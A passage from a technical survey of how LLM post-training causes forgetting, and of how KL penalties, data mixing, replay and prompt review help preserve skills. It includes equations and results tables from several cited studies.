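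The benefit of mixing in general data is equally untested. Pretraining text might help because its loss rewards calibrated next-token predictions, but that doesn't ensure calibrated answers to questions. Xie and colleagues' result is the closest evidence, but their SFT data covered the same seven tasks on which they measured calibration. It shows that training on a task can repair calibration on that task, but doesn't show whether general data would protect calibration on tasks absent from training.

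## Anchoring to the starting model with a KL penalty

The most common protection against drift is the KL penalty toward the reference model. Developers introduced it mainly to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the model's language reasonable. Retaining old skills is a by-product. How well the penalty works depends on the direction of the KL divergence, the reference model, the strength β, and, most importantly for skills absent from the preference data, the prompts used to measure drift.

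### How training computes the penalty

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training estimates it from responses the model has just written. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, which lets training compute the penalty one token at a time. The simplest estimate is

k1 = log π(token) − log π_ref(token)

Many programs use another estimate that is never negative and usually less noisy. With s = π_ref(token)/π(token), it is

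k3 = s − 1 − log s

Suppose the trained model gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 50%, while the reference model gives them 25% and 75%. Then k1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while k3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both estimates average 0.14, which is the true reverse KL.

The KL penalty can go in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. RLHF with PPO subtracts β × k1 from the reward at each token and adds the reward model's score only at the end of the response. GRPO instead adds β × k3 to the loss and differentiates that term directly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both places while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics.

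| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | That of reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Not that of reverse KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Not that of reverse KL | Stable |

Putting k1 in the loss provides no protection. Its average gradient is zero, as it is when a model is trained to imitate its own samples, so the term adds only noise.

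Because the penalty is summed over tokens, some kinds of drift also incur only a small penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* analyzes a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. The model can collapse onto one answer with little penalty, because changing only the final answer is penalized at a few tokens, while changing the whole line of reasoning is penalized at many.

### Reverse and forward KL

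Although k3 averages to the reverse KL, its gradient in the loss belongs to a different penalty. For a single token, the average gradient is

−Σ π × (π_ref/π) × ∇ log π = −Σ π_ref ∇ log π

which is the gradient of forward KL. GRPO's usual penalty therefore acts as a forward KL at each token, though only as a continuation of text that the trained model wrote.

In principle, forward KL protects neglected behaviour better than reverse KL. In the earlier example, where the model replied in French 10% of the time before training and 0.1% afterwards, forward KL pushes the log odds of French back up about 21 times as hard. But nearly all of that push comes from French replies the model samples, and the chance of seeing even one in 16 samples is about 1.6%.

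Shah and colleagues got better results from putting k1 in the reward, which gives the true gradient of reverse KL, than from putting k3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics with k1 and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama scored 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. These are relative differences between two penalties, so they don't show whether either one preserves science skills better than no penalty.

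Developers can also correct k3 itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiply it by a ratio that equals 1 for a fresh sample but has a nonzero gradient. This adds the missing part of the gradient, so the average gradient matches that of reverse KL.

### Fixed and refreshed references

A KL penalty cannot preserve a skill that the model gained after developers froze the reference model. If the model learns mathematics after that point, the penalty pulls it back toward a version that was worse at mathematics. A developer who wants to protect each stage's gains has to copy the model after that stage and use the copy as the reference for the next one.

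Some developers also replace the reference within a stage. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty began to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the developers made the current model the new reference and cleared the optimizer's stored state. In one case, they did this after scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and the scores recovered.

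The final model gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These results show that long training with resets can keep improving the skills it rewards. They provide little evidence about absent skills, because the training data covered every category in the evaluation. The developers also changed the data, response lengths and rewards between runs, so the new reference may not account for all the gains.

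Resetting the reference model between rounds of training weakens the tie to the original model. At the exact optimum, one round multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), apart from a constant. If the resulting model becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds the factor is exp(nr/β), the same as for a single round with a penalty of β/n.

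However, training does not usually reach the exact optimum, so the path it takes affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and shrinking the penalty as β/n. Both methods have the same optimum, but resetting worked better. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the model near a good region it has already found.

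A KL penalty can also use a reference model so recent that it doesn't protect old skills. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so they had no earlier skills to forget. The penalty kept each model close to the version that had just generated the samples. This made learning steadier when rewards were sparse, where GRPO's errors grew without the penalty.

### Strength, and the case for dropping the penalty

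With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum under reverse KL multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). If the starting model is right 30% of the time, the optimal accuracy is 54% with β = 1 and 99.99% with β = 0.1. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes β = 0.04 as a common value for RLVR and treats β = 1 as a stress test. At β = 0.04, the optimum is almost the same as with no penalty.

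Accuracy is low at β = 1 because the penalty discourages the model from abandoning its usual mistakes just as it does its usual right answers. Only the reward distinguishes between them, so on a prompt without a reward, the penalty preserves both.

Many RLVR recipes have dropped the penalty since 2025. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, which removes most of the penalty's original purpose. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, also sets β to zero.

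DAPO's results are weak evidence that dropping the penalty is harmless. Its changes to GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%, but DAPO doesn't report the effect of removing the penalty separately. AIME is also a mathematics competition, so accuracy on it doesn't measure changes in translation or conversation.

*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on a model that handles images and text. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning improved faster and it scored higher for most of the run, but then it began to decline. With the penalty, the model kept improving and consistently did better on general benchmarks. This is what we would expect if the penalty slows new learning but protects some older skills.

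Other tests concern stability more than retention. A visual-spatial reasoning run in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) collapsed without a penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. NVIDIA used the same value. Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty also stabilized training on outdated samples, which are common when generation and training run in parallel. A penalty this weak hardly changes the optimum, so it presumably helps by keeping training stable on the way there.

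In theory, even a tiny penalty also differs from none. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that as a positive β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. Real training can still fail to reach this optimum.

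The best penalty strength seems to depend on the subject and the starting model. DeepSeek's developers found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none, while other domains needed different strengths. NVIDIA argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models that have not gone through SFT. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that training failed on some problems even when the model occasionally solved them, and that dropping the penalty did not help.

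### Measuring drift on the right prompts

PPO and GRPO normally compute the KL penalty on the current training prompts. During chat training, the penalty therefore limits changes to the model's chat answers directly, but limits changes to its mathematics only indirectly. Drift on other prompts can be much larger, as in the earlier one-parameter model. Increasing β reduces this drift only indirectly, and in InstructGPT it did not fully recover the lost benchmark scores.

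A developer who knows which skill is at risk can measure drift on prompts that use it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) sets aside prompts for preservation and applies forward KL, or a related measure, to them. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) applies the idea to two-stage training. It trains three Qwen3 models on mathematics for 200 steps, then on chat for 600 or 800 steps, with a reward model scoring the chat replies.

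Before chat training, the researchers froze a copy of each model as the reference and drew 512 prompts from the mathematics data. The reference generated eight answers to each prompt, and a program checked them. Each chat update then included a small batch of these prompts, and the researchers applied the KL penalty only to that batch.

They also narrowed what the penalty covers. For one prompt, let Z be the reference's chance of answering correctly. The full forward KL splits into three parts:

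KL(π_ref‖π) = KL between the two accuracies + Z × KL among correct answers + (1 − Z) × KL among wrong answers

Their method, CoKL, applies the KL penalty only to the relative probabilities of correct answers. For example, suppose the reference model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and is otherwise wrong. If training raises these to 0.6 and 0.3, accuracy triples and the correct answers stay in a 2:1 ratio. The full forward KL is 1.03, but CoKL's penalty is zero. CoKL therefore doesn't penalize the model for correcting its old mistakes.

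The table gives average percent accuracy on three mathematics tests and the reward model's average score for chat. "Imitation" trains on the reference model's stored correct answers. The full KL penalties also use only the mathematics prompts, but they cover both right and wrong answers.

| Training | 0.6B, maths | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, chat | 4B, maths | 4B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
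| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No KL | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Imitation | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Most of the protection comes from including mathematics prompts at all. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics was 35.8% with full forward KL, compared with 4.1% without a penalty. CoKL's accuracy in mathematics was within 1 point of full forward KL's at every model size, and it scored between 1.2 and 6.9 points higher in chat.

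The comparison between forward and reverse KL is less reliable. The researchers tuned the baselines on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the best β was 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL. But 0.001 was the lowest value they tried for reverse KL, so a lower one might have done better. On the largest model, mathematics performance was far worse with reverse KL than with no penalty. A penalty that pulls the model toward one that is good at mathematics should not have that effect at its optimum, which suggests that the optimization failed.

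CoKL's theory also doesn't fully explain its results. The paper proves that the method allows perfect accuracy while preserving the mix of correct answers, but the proof assumes a reward for correctness on the same prompts. Chat training didn't reward correct mathematics. If the probabilities in the example fell from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.02 and 0.01, accuracy would be 3%, but CoKL's penalty would still be zero.

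Part of the protection comes from how the researchers estimate the penalty. When none of the model's eight new attempts at a problem is correct, the update imitates the reference model's correct answers. This happened for 16% of prompt groups with the smallest model and 3% with the largest. The researchers also tried explicitly discouraging drops in accuracy, but this did not consistently improve retention, and it lowered chat scores. They suggest that forgetting in this setting comes more from changes in the mix of correct answers than from a general loss of accuracy.

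The study had no baseline with the usual penalty on the chat prompts, so it doesn't measure how much better it is to apply the penalty to mathematics prompts. The researchers tested retention only in mathematics, for which they had stored prompts and a way to check answers. A skill that nobody thought to include would get no such protection. CoKL also adds computation. The smallest model's first training step took 323 seconds with it and 205 seconds without a penalty.

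### Preparing a model for later drift

A developer who releases a model can't require others to use a KL penalty when they tune it further. In February 2026, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* introduced FRPO, which tries to make the original training more durable by searching for a model whose reward would stay high after any later change within a given KL distance.

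For a model π, it considers every model Q whose KL(Q‖π), averaged over the training prompts, is at most ρ, and asks which Q would earn the least reward. The worst Q gives each response a probability proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/λ), where λ depends on the size of the ball. Apart from a constant, the reward that training should maximize becomes

−λ log Σ π(y) exp(−r(y)/λ)

FRPO also keeps the ordinary KL penalty toward the reference model. A large λ makes the robust score close to the average reward, while a small λ gives more weight to bad responses. Suppose one model always earns 0.7, and another earns 1 on 80% of its attempts and 0 on the rest. The first model's robust score is 0.7 for any λ. The second has a higher average reward, 0.8, but its robust score is only 0.32 when λ = 0.2, so the first model ranks higher under FRPO. When λ = 2, the second model's score rises to 0.76 and it ranks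 higher.

In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO, then applied ordinary SFT on 25,000 programming examples. Before SFT, both versions scored 73.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Afterwards, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the FRPO version, with λ = 2, scored 64.5%. Their programming scores were nearly identical, at 62.5% and 62.4%, so FRPO did not protect mathematics by preventing new learning. In separate experiments, FRPO also helped models keep refusing harmful requests after further tuning.

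FRPO protects the skill that its own reward measures. Its KL ball covers the prompts used in that training, so the theory doesn't guarantee that skills absent from those prompts will survive. FRPO can also conflict with staying close to an older model. Weakening the penalty toward the original reference during safety training, within limits that preserved helpfulness, produced models that kept their safety better under later tuning, because a tight anchor left less room to find a durable solution.

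To test how forgetting varies with model size, the same researchers gave GRPO safety training to Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, then tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, but larger models kept more of both at a given KL. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model at a KL of around 0.3 per token. The unpenalized runs in the CoKL study show a similar trend, with mathematics scores falling by 91%, 40% and 20% of their original values as model size increased. CapTrack found no such trend for most skills, so using a larger model is not a reliable substitute for testing each skill.

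## Mixing in general data and replaying earlier examples

A KL penalty limits drift only on the prompts where training measures it. Developers can preserve a skill more directly by continuing to train it, through data mixing or replay. Data mixing adds general text or examples of other tasks during reward optimization. Replay trains the model again on stored examples from an earlier stage or from earlier in the same run.

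Papers use "mixing" and "replay" loosely. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "replay" for adding public data sets on skills such as locating objects in pictures. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses "approximate replay" for open web text that stands in for unpublished pretraining data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) uses "replay" both for a model's original post-training data, which fits the strict sense, and for text that the same model generated for the purpose. The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's training came from GPT-3's own training set, so it counts as both general data and replayed data.

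Where the data comes from matters more than what it is called. Mixed-in data can cover skills that the current run never exercises, but successful examples saved from that run can't.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT's training

To recover the benchmark scores that plain PPO had lowered, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective. The result, PPO-ptx, raises

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

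The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's responses y, and it contains the reward and the usual KL penalty toward the SFT model, with β = 0.02. The second average is over passages z of pretraining text. It increases when the model gives real text a higher probability, as the pretraining objective did, and γ sets its weight. OpenAI used γ = 27.8, and setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO.

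The new term is a forward KL in disguise. If p is the distribution of pretraining text, then

average of log π(z) = −KL(p‖π) − H(p)

where H(p), the entropy of the text, doesn't depend on the model. Unlike GRPO's usual penalty, it doesn't depend on what the trained model happens to write. Pretraining text contains French at a fixed rate, however rarely the model writes it.

At each step, Ouyang and colleagues computed the PPO gradient, then the pretraining gradient, and added the two. They used eight pretraining passages for every response the model wrote. With only four, the model's fit to pretraining text often got worse during training. With 32, people rated the model somewhat better in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that doubled the training time. Even so, the largest PPO-ptx model needed less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain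 GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues ran two sweeps on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to compare mixing with a stronger KL penalty. In the first, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more reversed the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher coefficients lowered the reward, though people's ratings of the model hardly changed. In the second, they removed the pretraining term and raised the KL coefficient as far as 2.0, 100 times the default. Scores on the two tests still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty in this sweep pulled the model toward the original GPT-3, so a worse reference model can't explain the failure. It probably happened because the penalty measured drift on customers' requests, few of which resembled either test.

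Training still needs a KL penalty when pretraining text is mixed in. People gave poor ratings to models trained on the mix with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Mixing also slows forgetting but does not stop it, as the small model's decline during the longer run showed.

For the 175-billion-parameter model, mixing raised the zero-shot SQuADv2 score from 43.7 under plain PPO to 59.9, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3. The zero-shot DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, far below GPT-3's 27.5. The table shows the scores with mixing and how much of the gap between plain PPO and GPT-3 mixing closed.

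| Test | Zero-shot score | Gap closed | Few-shot score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 59.9 | 78% | 69.9 | All |
| DROP | 15.2 | 15% | 33.3 | 74% |
| QuAC | 41.6 | 88% | 47.0 | All |
| French-to-English translation | 34.3 | 69% | 36.8 | 76% |
| HellaSwag | 80.7 | All | 82.0 | All |

DROP is less of an exception than it looks, because mixing returned the PPO model to about the SFT model's zero-shot score of 15.8. Adding solved passages to the prompt closed most of the gap, which suggests that much of the remaining zero-shot loss came from a change in how the model answered.

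Mixing helped the smaller models mainly when the prompt contained examples. At 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters, it changed zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by 0.2 points or less but raised few-shot scores by 10 and 11 points. Pretraining text is full of lists and repeated formats, so training on it may strengthen the tendency to continue a pattern, which few-shot prompting depends on.

Mixing also undid part of an improvement on TruthfulQA. When the prompt told the largest model to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, its share of truthful answers fell from 94.4% under plain PPO to 61.0% with mixing. Without that instruction, it fell only from 75.5% to 71.2%. Web text contains many of the misconceptions the test asks about, which may explain part of the drop, but the larger drop with the instruction suggests that the model had also become less likely to give that reply. Mixing barely changed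 the contractors' overall preferences.

Later work mixed in other kinds of data. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes training a Chinese chatbot with an added next-token loss on SFT examples during reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando et al., 2024) proves that the common practice of finishing SFT before starting preference training can give a worse trade-off between the two objectives than training on both together.

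### Mixing in other tasks, and how to weight them

Phan and colleagues first re-tested open vision-language models that other groups had trained to reason. They compared models built on Qwen2.5-VL with their starting models on six benchmarks of tasks that need little reasoning, such as reading text in pictures and judging their aesthetics. The reasoning models generally did worse on perception and on robustness to unfamiliar images. One model from a different family, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, scored close to its SFT version. Its developers had trained it with a mixture of rewards that went beyond mathematics and reasoning. Phan and colleagues suspect that this protected it, though the re-test can't confirm this.

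Adding data for other tasks raises the question of how much weight each should get. In Phan and colleagues' runs, some rewards levelled off up to three times faster than others. Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weights during training. For each objective, it compares the average loss over the latest window of steps, μ, with the average over the window before, μ′. It also measures the loss's variability over both windows, σ. It then computes

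- c = μ′/μ, which is above 1 if the loss has recently fallen
- i = σ/(μ + μ′), which is larger if the loss is unstable
- weight = K exp((c + i)/T) / Σ exp((c + i)/T)

where K is the number of objectives, the sum runs over all of them, and T is a constant, set to 5.

Suppose RECAP is weighting an answer-format reward that has levelled off (c = 1, i = 0), a perception objective that is improving (c = 1.5, i = 0.1), and a reasoning reward that is level but unstable (c = 1, i = 0.3). Their weights are 0.94, 1.06 and 1.00, so RECAP weights them almost equally at this setting.

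The rule can also give slightly less weight to a skill whose loss is rising than to one that has stopped changing, which is odd for a method meant to prevent forgetting. Phan and colleagues describe it as favouring objectives that are slow to converge, but by their definition c is highest for those that are improving quickly. If the loss on a skill rises by a quarter from one window to the next, c is 0.8, and the jump adds only about 0.08 to i.

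In the larger of two experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on visual reasoning problems. The mixed runs also included data on locating objects and reading text in images. "Equal mixing" in the table uses the same data as RECAP but with fixed weights, and the row below it adds a KL penalty with β = 0.01. LISA tests whether the model can pick out part of an image, and MMMU-Pro and MathVerse test reasoning.

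| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 52.9 |
| Equal mixing | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 | 51.6 |
| Equal mixing with KL | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 50.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 | 54.7 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered only two of the nine scores, LISA by a large amount and text reading by less. Equal mixing restored the LISA score, for which the mix had closely related data, but slowed progress on reasoning enough to lower the overall average. It didn't restore text reading, even though the mix included text-reading data. Adding the KL penalty did, but it hurt reasoning further. In the reported runs, RECAP avoided this trade-off between reasoning and the other skills.

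In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, RECAP also beat equal mixing on all six tests, and it matched or beat MoDoMoDo, which trains a series of trial models to choose a fixed mixture. These gains are surprisingly large for such small changes in weight, and run-to-run variation may account for part of them.

Mixing affected the model's writing as well as its scores. With RECAP, the written reasoning on the reasoning task shrank from about 67 words per question to 27. This unintended change saves computing time and did not reduce accuracy.

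### Forgetting within a single run

A model can also forget how to solve problems that are still in its training data. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, using runs that drew their prompts from a fixed set.

GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all of them are right or all are wrong. With eight answers per prompt, a prompt that the model solves with probability p therefore provides a signal with probability

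1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

When rewards are compared within a group of eight sampled answers, a prompt contributes to the update only if the group contains both correct and incorrect answers. The chance of this is 99% when the model's probability p of answering correctly is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.95 and 8% when p is 0.01. As the model masters some prompts, the updates increasingly come from others. Because all prompts share the same parameters, those updates can change the answers to the mastered ones.

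A small decline can correct itself. If the model's success rate on a mastered prompt drops from near 100% to 80%, some groups contain wrong answers again, and the prompt again provides a training signal. But if an update pushes the success rate down to 0.1%, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing a right answer, so training rarely has one to reinforce. Shen and colleagues call both kinds of decline endogenous forgetting, because the training run itself changes which prompts and answers it effectively trains on.

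Average accuracy can hide this, so they split it into two measures. For each test question, let m(0) be the model's pass@1 at the start, m(t) its current pass@1, and m* its best so far.

- Attained gain is the average of m* − m(0).
- Unrecovered loss is the average of m* − m(t).

The net change in accuracy is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Suppose success on one question rises from 20% to 80% and stays there, while success on another rises from 60% to 90% and then drops to 50%. Averaged over the two questions, the attained gain is 45 points and the unrecovered loss is 20, so accuracy has risen by 25 points. A developer who looked only at that rise wouldn't know that the model had become worse at the second question than it was before training.

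Random error inflates both measures, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Shen and colleagues address this by using half the sampled answers to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to score it. This correction tends to understate forgetting.

They then tested whether the order of the training data can cause forgetting without reinforcement learning. They saved the answers that GRPO had reinforced in six combinations of model and task. Then they trained each starting model on those answers with SFT, once in the original order and once shuffled, with identical data and settings. The table shows three of the six cases, in percentages or percentage points.

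| Task and model | Order | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 23.2 | 51.9 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| | Shuffled | 26.0 | 59.4 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 53.2 | 71.2 | 41.8 | 12.4 |
| | Shuffled | 57.0 | 77.6 | 37.5 | 4.3 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 51.0 | 79.6 | 54.0 | 9.5 |
| | Shuffled | 47.9 | 79.2 | 48.6 | 7.2 |

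In all six cases, the original order led to a higher attained gain and a higher unrecovered loss. The shuffled version finished with better pass@1 in four cases and better pass@64 in five. The order alone can therefore make a model forget more and reduce its solution coverage. We can't infer from this experiment how much of the forgetting in an actual GRPO run comes from the order, because a model that imitates saved answers learns differently from one that samples its own.

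The result also doesn't depend entirely on mastered prompts dropping out. When Shen and colleagues put back the answers from groups that were all correct, the original order still caused more forgetting in every case. The answers to each prompt change during a run, which may be enough to displace earlier solutions.

### Replaying the model's own successes

Shuffling isn't possible in a live run because it would need answers the model hasn't written yet. Replay gets part of the benefit by mixing old answers with new ones. Shen and colleagues store each correct answer the model writes during GRPO. At every later step, they sample stored answers and add their average log probability per token, weighted by λ = 0.1, to the objective. This term is SFT on the model's own correct answers, and it amounts to a forward KL from the stored answers to the current model.

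The sampling favours prompts the model recently did badly on. A prompt's priority is 1 minus its latest measured success rate, so one at 25% has three times the priority of one at 75%. The priority drops to zero after a replay and recovers over one pass through the data, so the same few prompts don't dominate.

The table compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus replay, in percentages or percentage points. Cryptarithms are sums in which letters stand for digits.

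| Task and model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, replay | Pass@64, before training | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, replay | Unrecovered loss, GRPO | Unrecovered loss, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Cryptarithms, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
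| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

The clearest case is Qwen3-8B on mathematics. With replay, its unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and its pass@1 rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Its attained gain was smaller with replay (22.1 points, compared with 28.2 without), so the higher pass@1 came from keeping more of what it had learned.

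Replay raised pass@64 above its level under ordinary GRPO in every case. On mathematics and programming, it prevented most of the loss of coverage, but pass@64 remained slightly below its level before training. On the two kinds of puzzle, coverage grew even under ordinary GRPO, and replay increased it further.

Forgetting can stop learning, as happened with cryptarithms. The untrained model solved them on only 0.4% of its attempts. Ordinary GRPO stopped improving within about 150 steps, as the share of training prompts with both right and wrong answers fell to zero. Its pass@1 and pass@64 were then identical, so the model solved each puzzle either every time or never. With replay, the model could relearn puzzles it had stopped solving, and its pass@1 nearly doubled. Ordinary GRPO's unrecovered loss of 0.2 doesn't indicate good retention, because the model had learned much less that it could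 forget.

Shen and colleagues also compared replay with a KL penalty toward the starting model, using β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On mathematics, both penalties slowed learning but still left more unrecovered loss than replay, and neither matched replay's pass@1 or pass@64. On programming, the starting model already solved most problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited new learning.

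This is expected with a frozen reference model, which can't preserve solutions the trained model learned later. Refreshing the reference during training might help, but these experiments didn't include that.

Replay also made training more stable. On mathematics, ordinary GRPO collapsed at the two highest learning rates tested, and a KL penalty did not consistently prevent this, but the runs with replay kept improving. Shen and colleagues also tried storing past scores instead of past answers. They compared each answer with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for its prompt, so that a group of failures would still produce an update. On programming, this raised pass@1 but left much more unrecovered loss than replay did, presumably because the update could make the new failures less likely but couldn't reinforce the old solutions.

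The tests used only the kind of task each model was trained on, either mathematics or puzzles, so the results show that replay protects skills within the training tasks. They do not show whether it also protects translation or conversation, for which the store would contain no examples. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

### Reviewing problems the model has mastered

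Shen and colleagues' sampling rule gives a prompt a priority of 1 − 1 = 0 if its last group was entirely correct, so the prompt normally isn't replayed until it is drawn again and the model makes a mistake. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these prompts.

The ReMind method keeps a queue of prompts on which every sampled answer was right, but it doesn't store the answers. A newly mastered prompt has a 25% chance of joining the queue. Every fifth training step, prompts from the queue replace up to 10% of the batch, which makes them about 2% of all the prompts the model trains on. The model writes new answers to them. If all the answers to a prompt are right, the prompt leaves the queue. Otherwise, it goes to the back for another review. Any mixture of right and wrong answers also gives GRPO a signal to learn from.

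In one run, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) produced such a mixture. Qin and colleagues interpret this as partial forgetting, but chance could produce a similar figure. A model with a constant 97% success rate on each prompt would make at least one mistake in about 22% of groups of eight answers. Their experiment on timing is stronger evidence of forgetting. Starting from the same checkpoint, they reviewed one set of prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of the immediate-review run.

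Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was trained on visual reasoning and tested on eight benchmarks of reasoning and general image understanding. RePO performed best of the three tested methods that reuse stored answers.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| GRPO | 60.3% |
| RePO | 62.0% |
| GRPO with random review of mastered prompts | 62.4% |
| GRPO with random review of any earlier prompts | 62.9% |
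| GRPO with ReMind | 64.1% |

Three more runs of ReMind averaged 64.2%, with almost no variation, though the GRPO figure comes from a single reference run. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier prompts gave about 70% of ReMind's improvement, so most of the benefit came from seeing some prompts again, and the queue added the rest. When review was increased to 10% of training, average accuracy was only 62.8%, possibly because review displaced new problems.

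Each run had solved about 500 validation problems at some point. By the end, GRPO was getting about 190 of these wrong and ReMind about 155, so ReMind's lead came mainly from forgetting less. But some prompts were still forgotten after review. Among prompts that had passed a review and left the queue by step 200, 11.5% later failed a stricter test with 16 answers, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts under ordinary GRPO.

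The Self-SFT experiments showed that imitating a fixed set of old answers can itself cause forgetting. Reviewing with fresh answers avoids this risk, but it can only help if the model still gets at least one right. Once a solution has become too rare to sample, a stored copy may be the only way to recover it.

### Web text and a KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning

Mixing and a KL penalty can also work together. Riemer and colleagues tested the combination in SFT, without any reward. They tuned four Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks such as simplifying text and composing headlines, with 1,000 training examples per task. They used LoRA adapters less than 0.5% of each model's size.

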